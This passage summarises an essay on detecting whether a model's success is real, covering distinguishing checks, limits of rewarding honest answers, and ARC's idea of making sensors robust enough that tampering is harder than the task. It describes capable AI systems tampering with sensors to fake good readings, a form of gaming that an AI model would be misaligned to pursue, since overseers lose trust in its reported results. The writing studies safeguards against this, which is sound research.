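In the cow and camel pool, the pasted-cow check tells the mechanisms apart, and SHIFT worked because features about gender are easy to recognize. If no efficient check exists, neither a more skilled inspector nor rewarding a model for honest answers can supply the missing bits. ARC suggests making sensors so robust that tampering is harder than doing the task, so that a search for good sensor readings would usually find real successes first. This raises the share of good candidates without changing the inspection. According to the essay, the approach's success could depend heavily on how the predictive model generalizes to new situations, and the most capable AI systems might be kept from tampering only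 because the defenders hold more physical power.
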